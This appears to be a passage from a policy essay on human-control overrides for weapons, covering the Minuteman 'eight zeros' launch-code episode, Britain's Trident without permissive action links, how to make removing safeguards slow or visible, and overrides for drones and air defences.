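Robert McNamara, defense secretary at the time, believed he had made sure the missiles got locks. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts how Bruce Blair told him decades later that the locks had been installed but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". Strategic Air Command had set the combination to eight zeros because it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a real order.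 The crews' checklist required them to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit.

The Air Force denied this when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair replied in 2015 with passages from the missile's manuals. In the 1973 text, the code switches were normally to be set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch that enabled the missiles, but none for entering a code. A 1978 revision added that step, after Strategic Air Command installed new panels that needed a code from outside. Blair also quoted the command's official history for 1977, which describes the change as removing the enabling code from the launch centre so that the crew could no longer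 launch independently.

This evidence strongly favours Blair on the main point. The Air Force's sentence might be literally true if the zeros were just the switches' resting position and nobody thought of them as a code, but then the crews had needed no secret code at all, which was no better as a safeguard. Bellovin makes a fairer technical objection, that the Minuteman panel controlled the missile and so was not a permissive action link, which locks the warhead. Both devices, however, were supposed to keep weapons unusable without permission from higher command.

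For about 15 years, this override existed in name only, and the defense secretary who had insisted on it did not know. Feaver describes a general "paradox of control" that fits this case. The more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more they look for ways around the restrictions, and the leaders may never find out.

The safeguard became effective only in 1977, during the Cold War. Blair had been pressing for this and had published an article that year on the danger of terrorists seizing a launch centre. But by his later account, Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts. A sleeping officer cannot watch a colleague, so the command needed a technical lock to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. Crews had already been sleeping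 on duty for years, in violation of the rule, and the Air Force had tolerated it.

The new codes then stayed in use through the tense early 1980s, and crews still need them today. This is some evidence that a working override can last through intense rivalry, but we can't infer from it whether one would last through a long war that a nuclear state was losing.

### Why Britain did without them

In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, urged the defence secretary to fit nuclear weapons with locks called permissive action links, so that the weapons would be under "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders. Neither the navy nor the air force fitted the locks, according to *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a 2007 BBC report. The air force retired its last nuclear bombs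 in 1998, still without the locks.

AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) explains that British submarine commanders could still, in theory, fire without a code from the prime minister. The UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* confirms that Britain's Trident missiles have no permissive action links. Authority to fire passes from the prime minister through the navy's chain of command.

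The navy's reply to Zuckerman sounds like wounded pride, but Britain also has a serious reason to avoid codes. It has few submarines, and a surprise attack on London might kill everyone able to send them a code. If the submarines needed that code to fire, the last British weapons would be unusable just when Britain was supposed to rely on them to deter or retaliate. The United States has more submarines and more places from which to send a code, so adding codes to its submarines in 1997 was less risky.

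Britain depends on people instead. James Acton (2007) reports hearing from senior navy figures that a commander whose sealed letter said to retaliate might still use his own judgement. That discretion could prevent a mistaken launch, but it could also weaken deterrence. Neither country has had an unauthorised launch from a submarine, so the record cannot show which approach is safer.

### If a state can remove a safeguard, it can remove an override

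A government that would drop a rule requiring human approval could also hand out the codes or connect the missing cable. Designers cannot stop the state that owns the weapons from doing this, but they can make removing the safeguards slow, expensive, visible to others or dependent on several institutions.

Delay is useful because nuclear crises tend to be short. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. If officials need six months to build and test a link between a warning program and the launch system, they cannot do it during a two-week crisis. They could do it during a long war or a decade of rivalry, but then there would be more time for somebody to object. However, the delay has to apply to every way around the override. Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons took two years to install, but headquarters could waive them in minutes by releasing the codes.

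The cost of removing an override offers less protection at the moment because the United States is replacing or modernising nearly all its nuclear forces, at an estimated $1.7 trillion over 30 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. Replacing a finished command system to get rid of one override would be extremely expensive, but leaving the override out of the new system costs nothing extra. The best time to require a physical barrier is therefore before the designers have settled how the new parts connect.

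To make the removal of safeguards visible, Kimball proposes that nuclear states regularly report their use of AI and their precautions to a standing group of government experts. The Arms Control Association also calls for independent audits. Foreign auditors would face the same obstacles as inspectors of drone software.

Domestic audits are more promising. An inspector could have found the Minuteman zeros without sophisticated methods, because they were printed in the technical manual. Any inspector who read the checklist in a launch centre would have learned that no code came from outside. The inspector would have needed a security clearance and a reporting line outside Strategic Air Command.

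Requiring several institutions to agree has the same weakness as the three checks. If three offices each have a 20 percent chance of agreeing to remove an override, and they decide independently, all three will agree less than 1 percent of the time. But if the same president can order all three to agree, they amount to a single check. Most of the offices in the Federation of American Scientists memo answer to the president, so requiring their agreement would guard better against a careless or hurried agency than against a president determined to remove the override.

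Congress is more independent, which is the best argument for putting limits in law, as the Senate committee's draft ban on AI launch decisions would do. Feaver mentions proposals to require that other cabinet members certify some launch orders, or that the president consult Congress first in certain situations. He warns that these raise constitutional questions about the president's powers as commander in chief. Congress might also share the president's fear and go along, much as three warning officers may all believe the same false report.

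None of this deals with workarounds. Feaver cautions that the procedures and people around radical hardware solutions may undo them, and the Minuteman panel supports him. An override is more likely to last if its operators can still do their jobs. A crew has less reason to tape the code to the wall if the lock opens reliably when a valid code arrives. Spending on backup radios may therefore preserve the lock better than another regulation against tampering.

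### Overrides for conventional weapons

Some conventional weapons already have simple overrides, such as the PIN on a Ukrainian guidance module and the stop switch on a ship's gun. Copying the full set of nuclear overrides would make little sense. Requiring a second person to approve every drone strike would double the staff, and a sailor with only seconds to judge a missile has no time to consult a second officer. A cheap quadcopter may have one camera and no room for another kind of sensor, so even if three programs on board examine the picture, mud on the lens can defeat all of them.

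Overrides on conventional weapons should be easier to accept in one respect, because the "always" requirement is much weaker. If one drone misses, the unit can send another. An override that wrongly stopped 5 percent of attacks would be annoying but would not undermine the country's defence. Weapons that protect a ship or a city are an exception, because one wrongly blocked shot may mean that the ship or city is hit.

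The state also has less reason to accept the drawbacks of the check, since a mistaken drone strike does not threaten its survival. The most practical designs therefore put the check before launch and have it cover many attacks at once. Headquarters could hold the code for a mode in which drones choose their own targets and release it for a given area and day. Crews would enter the code while they still had a link to the drones, so jamming over the target would not block it. Commanders would keep control over a decision they care about, and a captured drone would be less useful to the enemy. But in a week of hard fighting, headquarters might release the code to every unit and never withdraw it, as Wiesner had allowed for in 1962.

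Air defence batteries have more to gain from a second source of information. A working backup identification mode and a direct link to headquarters would have given the Patriot crew in 2003 two independent checks on the computer. An army has its own reason to want such checks, because they help it avoid shooting down its own pilots.

The case for something close to nuclear standards is strongest where a conventional weapon could strike an enemy's nuclear forces or the systems that command them. Su and colleagues warn that AI makes such attacks easier even for states with no nuclear weapons. A drone that strayed into an early-warning radar might look like the start of a nuclear strike. A geographic boundary in its software, which only headquarters could lift, would prevent that while barely hindering most operations. But an army at war may want to hit those targets, as Ukraine did in June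 2025 when it attacked bombers belonging to Russia's nuclear forces.
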